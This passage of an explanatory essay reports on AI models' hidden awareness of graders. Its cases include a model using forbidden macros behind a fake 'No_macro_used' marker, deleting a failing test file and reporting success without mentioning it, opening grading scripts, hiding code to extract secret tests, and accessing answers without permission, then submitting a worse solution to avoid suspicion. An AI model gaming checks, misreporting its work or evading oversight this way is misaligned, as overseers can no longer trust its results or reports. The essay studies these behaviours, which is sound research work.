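Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two cases from training. In one, the model had to complete a task without using macros (small automated scripts). It used them anyway and set an unused variable named "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its code. In the other, it had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion.

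The model wrote nothing about graders in either case. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. For the unused variable, the explanations described a marker meant for potential checkers and a possible way to evade detection. For the deleted file, explanations for about 10% of the tokens mentioned a grader, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. A different method, which looks for individual concepts in the activity, found signs of knowing rule-breaking but none of a grader. Anthropic suspects that this method was too limited to find them. Anthropic calls such hidden reasoning rare and did not test whether it affected what the model did.

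Later evidence fills some of that gap. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8. It also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder to cheat on, and did so increasingly during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's reward fell and its behaviour changed, though by Anthropic's account mostly in superficial matters of style and presentation.

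An unused variable called "No_macro_used" also suggests a fairly crude idea of the grader. It might fool a program that searches for certain words, but a person reading the code would see the macros below it. Being aware of a check is very different from accurately predicting what it will catch.

When the grader is a program, a model may not need to predict how it will grade. On certain tasks, some versions of o3 opened the grading script or searched for it in up to a third of attempts. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. A model can't look up a human evaluator's judgment the way it can inspect files and test suites, so it still has to guess.

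One incident with Claude Mythos comes closer to guessing about a person. The model had accessed the correct answers to a task without permission, and it deliberately submitted a slightly worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This requires some idea of what an overseer would notice and conclude. That idea was accurate only if a real overseer would have been suspicious of the perfect score but not of the slightly worse one.
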